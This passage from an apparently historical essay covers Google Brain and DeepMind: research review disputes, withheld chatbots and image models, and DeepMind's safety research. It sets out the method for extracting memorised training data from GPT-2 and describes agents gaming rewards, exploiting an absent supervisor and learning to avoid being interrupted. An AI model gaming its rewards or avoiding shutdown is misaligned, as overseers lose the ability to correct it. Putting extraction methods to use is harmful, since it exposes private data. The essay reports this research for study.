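Google had long checked its researchers' papers for trade secrets and similar problems before publication. In December 2020, a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), revealed an additional review for "sensitive topics". Three employees said the policy began that June. Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services, face analysis, China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

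The reporters found at least three papers whose authors had come under pressure to make Google's technology look better. One was about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests videos on YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said they need not hide from real challenges. The draft raised concerns that these systems could spread disinformation, treat people unfairly and increase political polarisation. The published version said instead that the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the authors removed every reference to Google's products.

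A paper on translation softened a remark about Google Translate's mistakes after reviewers asked for the change. The remaining paper, like Gebru's, dealt with a danger of large language models, and Google allowed it to appear under the company's name.

### Extracting training data from a language model

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2020) showed that an outsider could recover passages from a model's training data just by getting it to generate text. Nicholas Carlini, the lead author, worked at Brain, and his 11 co-authors included three others at Google and researchers at OpenAI, Apple and four universities.

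Many researchers had assumed that large models would memorise very little, because they associated memorising with overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training data than on new text. GPT-2 hardly overfitted, since its loss, or prediction error, was only about 10% lower on the training data. But this was an average, and the model could still have memorised a few passages word for word.

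The team generated 600,000 passages with the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. For a third of them they gave the model no opening words. For another third they made the first few words unusually random, and for the rest they supplied a few words from the web. They then had to work out which passages the model had memorised. A natural clue is low perplexity, which means that the model predicts the text well. For a text of n tokens, which are words or parts of words,

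perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100.

Perplexity alone is a poor test because GPT-2 also predicts repetitive text well, such as "I love you" repeated many times. The team therefore looked for passages that GPT-2 predicted much better than some other program did. One such program was zlib, a common file-compression tool. Suppose two passages both have a log perplexity of 0.4, but zlib can shrink one, a repeated phrase, to 400 bits and the other, a list of addresses, only to 4,000. Dividing 0.4 by these sizes gives 0.001 for the phrase and 0.0001 for the addresses. The low ratio for the addresses is suspicious because the list isn't repetitive, so GPT-2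 should have predicted it poorly unless the list was in the training data.

Carlini and colleagues applied six measures to each of the three groups of passages and examined 100 candidates for each combination, 1,800 in all. They searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI checked the candidates against GPT-2's training data. They found 604 distinct memorised passages. Among the passages that began with words from the web, 39 of the 100 candidates chosen by perplexity alone were memorised, as were 67 of the 100 chosen by the comparison with zlib. Many of the memorised passages were harmless, such as news stories and software licences, but 46 named individuals outside the news and 16 gave private people's contact details.

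GPT-2 could memorise text from a single document. It reproduced one random string of 87 characters that occurred ten times in one document and nowhere else. Larger models memorised more. The team tested web addresses repeated many times in one document, and the largest GPT-2 reproduced all those that occurred at least 33 times. The smallest reproduced none unprompted. When given the beginning of each address, it reproduced only one, which occurred 359 times. Bender and colleagues cited this greater memorisation as a further risk of building larger models.

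*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) put the verified share of training data recovered by the attack at about 0.00001%, but found that such attacks had been far more successful than earlier work indicated, because researchers had lacked a way to check most of the output.

Before the paper appeared, its authors exchanged more than 100 emails with Google's reviewers. They removed a draft warning that leaks of this kind could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. On 8 February 2021, Carlini emailed hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by the company's lawyers. According to BusinessLIVE, he said the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". He said they had also made the authors delete references to Google's technology and the finding that the model leaked copyrighted text.

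Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone, and said the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately. That could explain why they removed "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it does little to explain the change from "dangers" to "risks". Some of these edits were later undone, and the version now public calls one result worrying, uses the word "sensitive" freely and discusses Gmail's automatic suggestions.

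### What Google changed

At the staff meeting in February 2021, Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". He asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. By the end of June, a questionnaire would help researchers assess a project's risks, and most papers would need no extra checks. Ghahramani said Google needed to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

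Google also put Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, in charge of ten teams that worked on subjects such as racial bias and technology for disabled people. It brought in consultants to assess racial equity in its AI organisation and promised to change how it handled some employees' departures. These changes may have made reviews quicker and easier to understand. But managers did not announce at the meeting any independent body that researchers could appeal to if the company blocked a paper.

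### Suppression, management or labour relations

Google's actions suggest that it mostly wanted to avoid seeming to endorse "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". A week after Gebru left, Fortune (2020) reported that her departure had raised questions about whether Google was trying to conceal ethical concerns about an important technology. The company had a motive to do so, and its reviewers had weakened other papers. But "Stochastic Parrots" mainly brought together research that was already public, so retracting it would have hidden little. Google was also willing to let the paper appear without Google employees' names, which would have left every argument in place. And it published Carlini's paper, which contained a new and rather alarming result, though about a rival's model.

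Gebru's conflict with her managers explains the speed of her exit better than the paper does. Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson had also worked on the paper, and Google did not dismiss them. Open criticism did not always lead to dismissal either. Carlini attacked the lawyers' edits in an email to hundreds of colleagues and stayed at Google. Embarrassment had not stopped the company from dismissing people, because it dismissed Mitchell 11 days after his email. Unlike Gebru, Carlini did not lead a team and had not threatened to leave.

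The dispute also came at a bad time in Google's relations with its staff. According to Fortune (2020), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, accused Google of "terminations and intimidation in order to quell workplace activism". Gebru's message to the mailing list complained about working conditions, and only part of it concerned her paper. She also mentioned that lawyers she had hired the year before had threatened to sue the company. Managers who saw her as an activist might have been eager to accept her resignation. But the message can't have caused Google's order to retract the paper, because the order came first. Her earlier complaints might still have made managers less patient with her.

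Gebru, who is black, said that Google reviewed her work differently because of her identity. Testing this claim would require knowing how the company had treated comparable papers by other people. Dean's statement that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her colleagues is relevant, but it doesn't show that reviewers held this one to the usual standard.

Concern about Google's image best explains the order to withdraw the paper or remove the names. The quarrel over that order and Gebru's public complaint to colleagues best explain why she lost her job. Both decisions are part of Brain's record as well as Google's, because Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the final decision about the paper. Dean had supported earlier research on safety and ethics, but his support evidently had limits when a paper criticised technology the company relied on.

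### DeepMind's paper on language models

In December 2021, a year after Gebru left Google, DeepMind published its own account of the dangers of language models, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021). The paper described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, harm from treating chatbots as human, and damage to jobs, equal access and the environment. It labelled each risk as observed, such as harmful stereotypes in voice assistants, or anticipated, such as cheaper disinformation. All 23 authors gave DeepMind as an affiliation, including Sean Legassick, who had helped to announce the company's ethics unit in 2017.

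Weidinger and colleagues cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" and discussed many of the same problems, including biased training data and people's readiness to trust fluent text. But a company could accept their paper more easily. They barely discussed the environmental impact of training models, which was the subject of Dean's complaint, and concentrated on the impact of running them, because Amazon had said that running models made up 90% of the demand for machine learning on its cloud service. They also thought there was a feasible way to reduce every risk they described, whereas Bender and colleagues had asked whether the world needed larger models at all.

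DeepMind's decision to publish the paper by Weidinger and colleagues doesn't show that it would have approved Gebru's paper a year earlier. The researchers started work in autumn 2020, at about the time Bender and Gebru submitted their paper, so the idea probably did not come from the controversy. But they finished in summer 2021, when blocking such a paper would have caused another scandal for Google's parent company.

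DeepMind's founding safety mission does not obviously explain the paper either. Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out superintelligence and other risks that depended on capabilities several years away. Most of the harms they described were closer to the interests of Google's Ethical AI team than to Shane Legg's early warnings. The mission may still have helped by making it normal at DeepMind to spend time on what could go wrong.

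Little is publicly known about how DeepMind treated its internal critics before 2023. According to Mind Matters' *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020), some of its researchers signed the open letter supporting Gebru, so they were willing to criticise their parent company in public. However, the letter was aimed at managers in California, not their own. DeepMind had no well-known case of a researcher losing their job after a dispute over a paper.

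The absence of a similar public dispute at DeepMind is weak evidence that it treated critics better. If a laboratory has one such dispute every five years on average, a laboratory a third of its size that treated critics the same way would have about a 72% chance of going five years without one. A dispute also becomes public only if somebody talks about it. Gebru was already well known, and Platformer obtained her email. An employee who leaves quietly under a confidentiality agreement may never be noticed.

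DeepMind's management could also have prevented disputes without making the laboratory more tolerant. At Brain, researchers chose their own subjects, so managers might not discover they disliked a project until somebody had written the paper. Leaders who direct research from the top can reject an awkward project before it starts, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

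## Chatbots and image generators that Google Brain did not release

Google was keeping its own chatbots from the public while it argued with Timnit Gebru about the dangers of language models. Between 2020 and 2022, Brain researchers described two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, and an image generator, Imagen. All three performed very well for their time, but Google did not put any of them on general release. It reversed course in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when it announced Bard, a chatbot that used some of LaMDA's technology.

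### Meena

The chatbot Meena started in about 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. By January 2020 it was a Brain project. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described a network with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

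To test it, the team asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, whereas a remark about Roger Federer is specific. The score, called SSA, is the average of the two percentages:

SSA = (sensibleness + specificity) / 2.

The second question stops a dull program from scoring well. The team built one that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Its replies made sense 70% of the time but were never specific, so its SSA was 35%. In free conversation, Meena scored 79%, people scored 86%, and Mitsuku, an earlier prize-winning chatbot, scored 56%. When the team compared versions of Meena, those that predicted the next word better also had higher SSA scores, which suggested that further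 progress might need little more than better prediction.

Neither question was about whether a reply was harmful. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) announced Meena on Google's research blog in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. Google said it would not release a public demonstration yet because of the challenges of "tackling safety and bias". MIT Technology Review wrote that this was probably wise, because Microsoft's chatbot Tay had started producing racist abuse within hours of its release in 2016.

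Such restraint was common at the time. The newsletter Import AI (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in stages over several months, and that Microsoft had published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without an interface for trying it out. Meena may also have been too slow for a product. A chatbot developer quoted by VentureBeat doubted that it could reply within five seconds on ordinary hardware.

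Meena's developers wanted at least a limited release like OpenAI's. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said in an article carried by Fox Business that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted these principles in 2018, after employees protested its work on a military drone project. Because Google's leaders made the decision, it is better evidence about Google than about Brain.

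### LaMDA and its safety ratings

Noam Shazeer, a Brain engineer who had helped invent the Transformer, joined De Freitas, and the team renamed the project LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues published the details in *LaMDA* in January 2022. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and the team had trained it on 1.56 trillion words.

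This time the team measured safety, using a list of objectives it wrote based on the AI Principles, such as avoiding harmful suggestions and unfair bias. Crowdworkers held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some chatted naturally, while others raised sensitive topics or tried to provoke replies that broke the objectives. Three other crowdworkers checked each reply. A reply counted as safe if, for each objective, at least two of them found no violation.

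The team used these ratings to fine-tune LaMDA, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example contained a conversation, a reply and a rating, so the network that wrote replies also learned to predict how people would rate them. When someone sends a message, LaMDA generates several possible replies and discards any whose predicted safety is too low. It ranks the rest by

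3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the predicted probability that people would describe the reply that way. Suppose one reply has probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and another has 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. Their scores are 3.3 and 3.7, so LaMDA sends the second reply, although the first is more likely to make sense. A reply that fails the safety check can't win however interesting it is.

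The method is one way to tackle scalable oversight, a problem described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Thoppilan and colleagues described their safety work, at a high level, as a process for "AI value alignment".

The team also taught LaMDA to check its claims with a search system, a calculator and a translator. In one conversation, its first draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. After searching, LaMDA replaced this with a sourced remark about her training in Japanese flower arrangement. The results for the largest model were:

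| Stage | Replies that made sense | Safe replies | Factual replies that sources supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.2% | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| After fine-tuning for quality and safety | 92.8% | 94.6% | 67.9% |
| After also learning to search | 92.3% | 95.2% | 73.2% |

Fine-tuning reduced the largest model's share of unsafe replies from 12% to 4.8% in a test that used deliberately provocative conversations. It also improved safety more than increasing the model's size did. Without fine-tuning, 84.8% of the replies from the smallest model, which had 2 billion parameters, were safe, compared with 88% from the largest. Fine-tuning raised the smallest model's share to 93.8%.

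These results still gave Google reasons to hesitate. More than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies lacked support from sources. In one conversation it correctly said that Yuri Gagarin had not landed on the moon, then said that he had brought back moon rocks. Thoppilan and colleagues also admitted that their crowdworkers had mostly found common problems and might have missed rare ones with severe consequences. Even rare failures could add up at Google's scale, since more than 500 million people used its voice assistant every month. If each had sent LaMDA one message a month and one reply in 10,000 had been unsafe, LaMDA would have given 50,000 unsafe replies a month.

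Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, who had contributed to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", also co-wrote the LaMDA paper. Google therefore still had people who had studied these dangers working on its chatbot research after its quarrel with Gebru.

### The developers leave

De Freitas and Shazeer believed that chatbots would change how people searched the internet. According to Fox Business, they asked Google to give outside researchers access to their chatbot, build it into the company's voice assistant and offer a public demonstration. The assistant's team ran some experiments with LaMDA, but executives refused to make it public, at least once citing Google's safety and fairness standards.

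Pichai personally asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose software lets people talk to imitations of figures such as Socrates. Shazeer later told Business Insider (2023) that large companies worry about products that "can say anything", and weigh "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain". He had an interest in presenting Google as timid, but he had also experienced its refusals himself. NBC Chicago reported that the pair rejoined Google in 2024. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that the deal cost Google more than $2 billion. Shazeer left Google again in June 2026 to join OpenAI.

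Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who worked with LaMDA, gave the company another reason for caution when he published conversations with the chatbot and claimed it was sentient. Google then put him on leave in June 2022 (Prater, 2022, *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*). According to Fortune (2022), the company said he had leaked confidential information and tried to hire a lawyer for the chatbot. Google investigated his claim and rejected it, and almost all the prominent AI researchers who commented also rejected it. Google later fired him.

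Five months earlier, Thoppilan and colleagues had warned that people might attribute a personality to such systems. Lemoine said that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but decided against it when his views caused controversy inside the company. He is the only source for this claim, but if he was right, Google had been closer to a release than its public caution suggested.

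### Imagen

Brain's Toronto team presented the image generator Imagen in May 2022. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) describes how it used a language model to turn a written description into numbers, and diffusion models to produce the picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. One diffusion model made a small picture and two others enlarged it. The team found that enlarging the language model improved the results more than enlarging the part that drew the picture.

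On a standard collection of captioned photographs, Imagen scored 7.27 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 scored 10.39 on FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones. Lower scores are better. When people compared Imagen's pictures with real photographs, they judged Imagen's more realistic about 39% of the time, or about 44% when the team left out pictures of people. A rate of 50% would mean the two were equally convincing. On 200 more difficult descriptions, people preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for both realism and accuracy.

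Saharia and colleagues decided not to release the image generator Imagen, its code or a public demonstration. They feared people would use it for harassment and misinformation. They also distrusted their training data, roughly half of which came from LAION-400M, a collection of pictures and captions from the web. An audit of that collection had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In the team's own small tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

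Brain researchers drew part of their argument for not releasing Imagen from Google's critics. They cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" when they acknowledged that Imagen inherited the biases of its language model, and cited Gebru's work on datasheets in support of better documentation. "Stochastic Parrots" had been published a little over a year earlier, and Google had ordered its employees to take their names off it.

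Saharia and colleagues knew about the audit and used the data anyway, so their concern for the people in the pictures limited what they released more than what they built. Keeping the model in the laboratory could prevent people from using it to harass strangers, but it didn't address the lack of consent from the people pictured, which the team had mentioned themselves.

### The Responsible Innovation team

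Google's Responsible Innovation team also reviewed projects centrally against the AI Principles. According to a January 2024 WIRED report, excerpted by OODA Loop, the team belonged to the compliance office in Google's global affairs division, so it was outside both laboratories. A DeepMind model intended for a Google product would presumably have needed the same approval as a Brain model.

Google says the review team approved text-to-speech technology, which turns writing into a realistic voice, for use in products if users consented and the company added privacy and security measures on users' devices. The team did not let the developers publish the models, because someone might use them to make deepfakes. This looks like a genuine attempt to weigh the technology's uses against its dangers.

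Google's responsible AI innovation team had about 30 people and completed more than 500 reviews in 2023, or about two every working day, according to Best of AI's summary of the WIRED report. One of those reviews concerned Bard, which Google launched that year. The team was part of the company whose products it judged, and Google broke it up soon afterwards, as Digital Watch reported in *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*.

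### DeepMind's chatbots

DeepMind did not release its language models to the public either. In December 2021 it described Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and in September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web and had learned from people's judgements of its replies. Sparrow had much in common with LaMDA, so DeepMind's founding safety mission is a poor explanation for the restraint unless Brain had copied that restraint from DeepMind. The two labs had some contact, since Thoppilan and colleagues cited DeepMind's paper on the risks of language models and thanked Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders. But Google had withheld Meena almost two years before that paper appeared. DeepMind also had less reason to release a chatbot. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that people inside the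 company generally saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in Google's products.

### How ChatGPT changed Google's mind

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. At a staff meeting about two weeks later, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had already had LaMDA for a while. Jeff Dean answered that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* explained that he meant the risk of giving people wrong information. He acknowledged that chatbots met "a need that people seem to have", as 9to5Google (2022) reported, and said that Google wanted to put such technology into real products.

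Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Bard's preview contained factual errors, and Mollman (2023) described its demonstration as "demoralizing" for employees. A few weeks later, employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans. Google said that there was a lot of excitement about chatbots and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Alba and Love reported that workers told Bloomberg in April that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

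If Google's leaders had been holding back on principle, a competitor's release should not have changed their minds so quickly, since ChatGPT did not make LaMDA's replies any safer or fairer. Google could reasonably defend the change by arguing that once millions of people were using one unreliable chatbot, a second would do less additional harm. That defence would be more convincing if Google had kept its standards and changed only its timetable, but according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, the company lowered its standards for Bard's release, which made some employees uneasy.

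Poor quality explains part of the delay. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product. LaMDA's invented facts support this claim, as does Microsoft's need to limit the length of Bing's conversations after users reported disturbing replies. But Google had still not solved these problems by February 2023. It also could have given LaMDA to outside researchers despite them, since researchers would have expected a flawed prototype and could have helped find its faults.

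Fear for the company's reputation fits the timing much better. Before ChatGPT, a public chatbot could embarrass Google, while keeping one private did little harm that its leaders could see. After ChatGPT, not having a public chatbot made Google look slow. Dean also gave his staff concern for Google's reputation as the reason, and Gizmodo reported that Pichai made the same point at the meeting.

The evidence that Google held back its chatbots to protect search revenue is less direct, and no executive publicly gave this as a reason for the earlier refusals. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, and current and former employees said that executives worried about the risk to it. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* quoted a Morgan Stanley analyst on the fear that language models would take users away from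 Google. Keeping LaMDA private could have protected the search business only until a rival's chatbot became popular, as ChatGPT did.

Ethical caution explains more of the decision to withhold Imagen than it does for the other systems. People preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's, so quality was hardly the problem, and an image generator was not an obvious threat to Google's search business. Imagen's developers gave detailed reasons for the decision and described it as their own. Google's executives may have agreed mainly because a racist picture would have been bad publicity, but the researchers who found and published its faults seem to have been worried about the people the pictures could hurt.

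## DeepMind's safety team and its attempts at separate governance

Brain and DeepMind both kept their chatbots from the public, but Brain had no obvious equivalent to DeepMind's permanent AGI safety team or to the DeepMind founders' years of trying to limit Google's control over what they built.

### The safety team

It is unclear when DeepMind set up the team. In November 2016 Business Insider reported that Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined DeepMind's "AI safety group", and that nobody outside seemed to know how old it was. Laurent Orseau had presented safety research from DeepMind that summer, so the safety work was at least a few months older. Even so, the first public signs of a team came more than five years after DeepMind's founding. The delay is consistent with Shane Legg's early view that safety could stay in the background until a team made serious progress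 towards AGI.

At least two of the recruits already cared about safety. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Leike was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group led by Nick Bostrom. Their interest in safety did not come from DeepMind's mission, just as Dario Amodei's and Chris Olah's did not come from Brain. But DeepMind had a safety team for them to join, while at Brain safety work was something a researcher could choose to do. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), Leike described his job as working on technical questions about making AGI safe.

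No team at Brain took over Amodei's agenda after he moved to OpenAI, whereas DeepMind's safety group continued after losing one of its team leads. Legg was leading DeepMind's safety work by 2017, and Leike led one of three teams in the technical AGI group by December 2019, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). Leike left for OpenAI in early 2021, as AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) recounts. DeepMind's group was later hiring for two teams, called Alignment and Scalable Alignment.

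The first useful figures for the group's size date from after the merger. In 2024 it had between 30 and 50 members, depending on who was counted, after growing by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in the first part of 2024. Those growth rates imply about 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022, but this estimate is rough because the rates depend on one particular definition of the group. A team of 50 would be less than 1% of Google DeepMind's roughly 6,000 employees in 2025.

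*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described the group as the laboratory's main team for technical work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) used almost the same words. DeepMind has had people working on these risks for at least ten years.

### Safely interruptible agents

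Orseau studied machines that people sometimes have to stop. He and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute presented *Safely Interruptible Agents* at a conference in New York in June 2016 (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016).

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 point for each box it brings in from outside and 0.6 for each box it sorts indoors. It should go outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it in before it earns anything. Going out now earns it 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors. Its owner only wanted to protect it from the rain but accidentally taught it to avoid the more valuable job. A more capable robot might learn to avoid the person with the switch.

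Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, even though people keep interrupting it. Whether an agent does this depends on how it learns. Many reinforcement learning programs keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-term value of taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target. Two common methods use slightly different targets:

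Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose r is 0, γ is 0.9, and the best next action is worth 10, but a person steps in and forces an action worth 2. Sarsa's target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the robot lowers its value estimate for whatever led to the interruption. Q-learning's target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as if nobody had stepped in. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense, and showed how to make Sarsa safely interruptible too.

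The proof applies only in the long run, and only if the interruptions leave the agent enough freedom to keep exploring. It also can't ensure that anyone is watching when the robot needs to be stopped, a gap that Raji and Dobbe found in this kind of research. The collaboration was modest in scale, and the University of Oxford quoted Orseau calling it "one of the first steps" towards AI safety research.

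DeepMind's founders were keen to publicise the paper. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* counted more than a hundred media articles that mentioned it, and noted that Demis Hassabis and Legg had both pinned tweets about it. Pinning a tweet takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of what they would have given up for safety, but it suggests they wanted people to associate DeepMind with the subject.

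### Learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) addressed the harder problem of giving a program a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. Christiano led the paper at OpenAI. His co-authors included Amodei, who had recently left Brain, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg at DeepMind.

A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chooses the better one. A neural network then learns a reward function, r̂, that would explain the choices. To score a clip, the network adds up the rewards it predicts for every step in it. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

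P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, the probability is about 73%. Chess ratings use the same idea to turn the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning.

Training adjusts the network to reduce −log P(the person's choice). In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, so an unexpected choice changes the network more. Meanwhile, the program learns to maximise the predicted reward, and its attempts produce new clips for the person to judge. The team trained several reward networks at once and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions differed most, so that people did not waste time on easy cases.

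The method needed little human feedback. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour. With about 700 choices per task, other simulated robots did nearly as well as they would have with the true reward. With 5,500 choices per Atari game, some programs did as well as those that could see the score, but others did much worse. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did, so the method was progress on scalable oversight.

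The program could still exploit mistakes in the reward it had learned. When the team collected all the human choices at the start instead of throughout training, one program playing the tennis-like game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Someone therefore has to keep checking the program as it learns new behaviors.

The method also assumes that a person can recognise good behaviour on sight, as with a backflip, but few people could judge the design of a computer chip this way. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike later worked on at DeepMind, is a proposal to train simpler AI assistants by the same method, for example to estimate a chip's speed or find security flaws, and use them to help people judge the whole design. However, an assistant's mistakes could mislead the people who depend on it.

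This paper is poor evidence for a simple contrast between the laboratories. OpenAI researchers led it, and one of them had begun his safety research at Brain. DeepMind contributed by employing people whose jobs gave them time to collaborate. OpenAI also benefited, later using this kind of human feedback to train ChatGPT.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

In November 2017, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple test environments. Each is a small grid that an agent crosses one square at a time, like a piece on a board. The designers gave the agent a visible reward, and in many of the grids they also kept a hidden score that measured what they really wanted. The hidden score let them detect an agent that earned plenty of reward by doing the wrong thing. These four grids show the idea:

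| Grid | What the agent gets a reward for | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Reaching the exit quickly | It pushes a box into a corner, where the box is stuck for good |
| Absent supervisor | Reaching the exit quickly, with a penalty for a forbidden short cut only if a supervisor is present | It takes the short cut when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that look watered | It steps on a square that makes every tomato look watered |
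| Lava | Reaching the exit without touching lava | The lava is in a different place after training |

The team tested two standard deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily. In the side-effects grid, for example, the agents took the shortest way out, which meant pushing the box into the corner. They earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden score. In the lava grid, they learned the original layout, then did poorly when the lava moved.

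The tests could look unfair because an agent can't pursue a score that it never sees. Leike and colleagues acknowledged this, but designers of real systems also leave things out of a reward without noticing. A more serious problem is that a programmer could pass any one test by adding a special rule about boxes or tomatoes that would be useless elsewhere. The grids therefore provide stronger evidence when a method fails than when it passes.

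The agents in the research learned by trial and error on tiny grids, and their mistakes required no intelligence beyond the ability to find a short route. Fortune (2017) made them sound more advanced than they were by describing the research as a test of whether algorithms might stray from safe behaviour "in the process of self-improvement".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," written by a group at Brain, had proposed a similar toy environment a year earlier, and several of DeepMind's gridworlds cover problems from its list. Of the three papers, the gridworlds paper is the best evidence that DeepMind's mission made a practical difference, because most researchers had little reason to spend months building environments in which ordinary agents would fail.

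### The ethics board

A safety team can warn a company of risks but can't stop it from going ahead, so DeepMind's founders wanted some protection when they sold the laboratory to Google in 2014.

The best named source for Google's promise of an ethics board is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind. In remarks quoted by the Oxford Martin School, he said that Google's offer was not the highest and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to "oversee and consult" on its work. He also said he was not privy to the details of the negotiations. His account fits the report that Hassabis turned down more money from Facebook, but it does not specify the board's powers. Google could have promised an advisory board much more easily than one that could veto a product.

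Google and DeepMind both declined to say who sat on the board. DeepMind was more open about a second board, which oversaw its health projects. Its existence was public, and it first met in June 2016, with plans to meet four times a year. DeepMind needed patients and hospitals to trust it, especially after the dispute over the Royal Free's records. No outside group had similar leverage over its AGI research, and the main board remained secret.

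Mustafa Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* says that Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours. Hassabis had an interest in how the story came out, but crediting Suleyman does little to flatter Hassabis, so this detail is easier to believe. Legg's fear of superintelligent machines was therefore probably not the only source of DeepMind's interest in governance.

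### The plan for a separate legal structure

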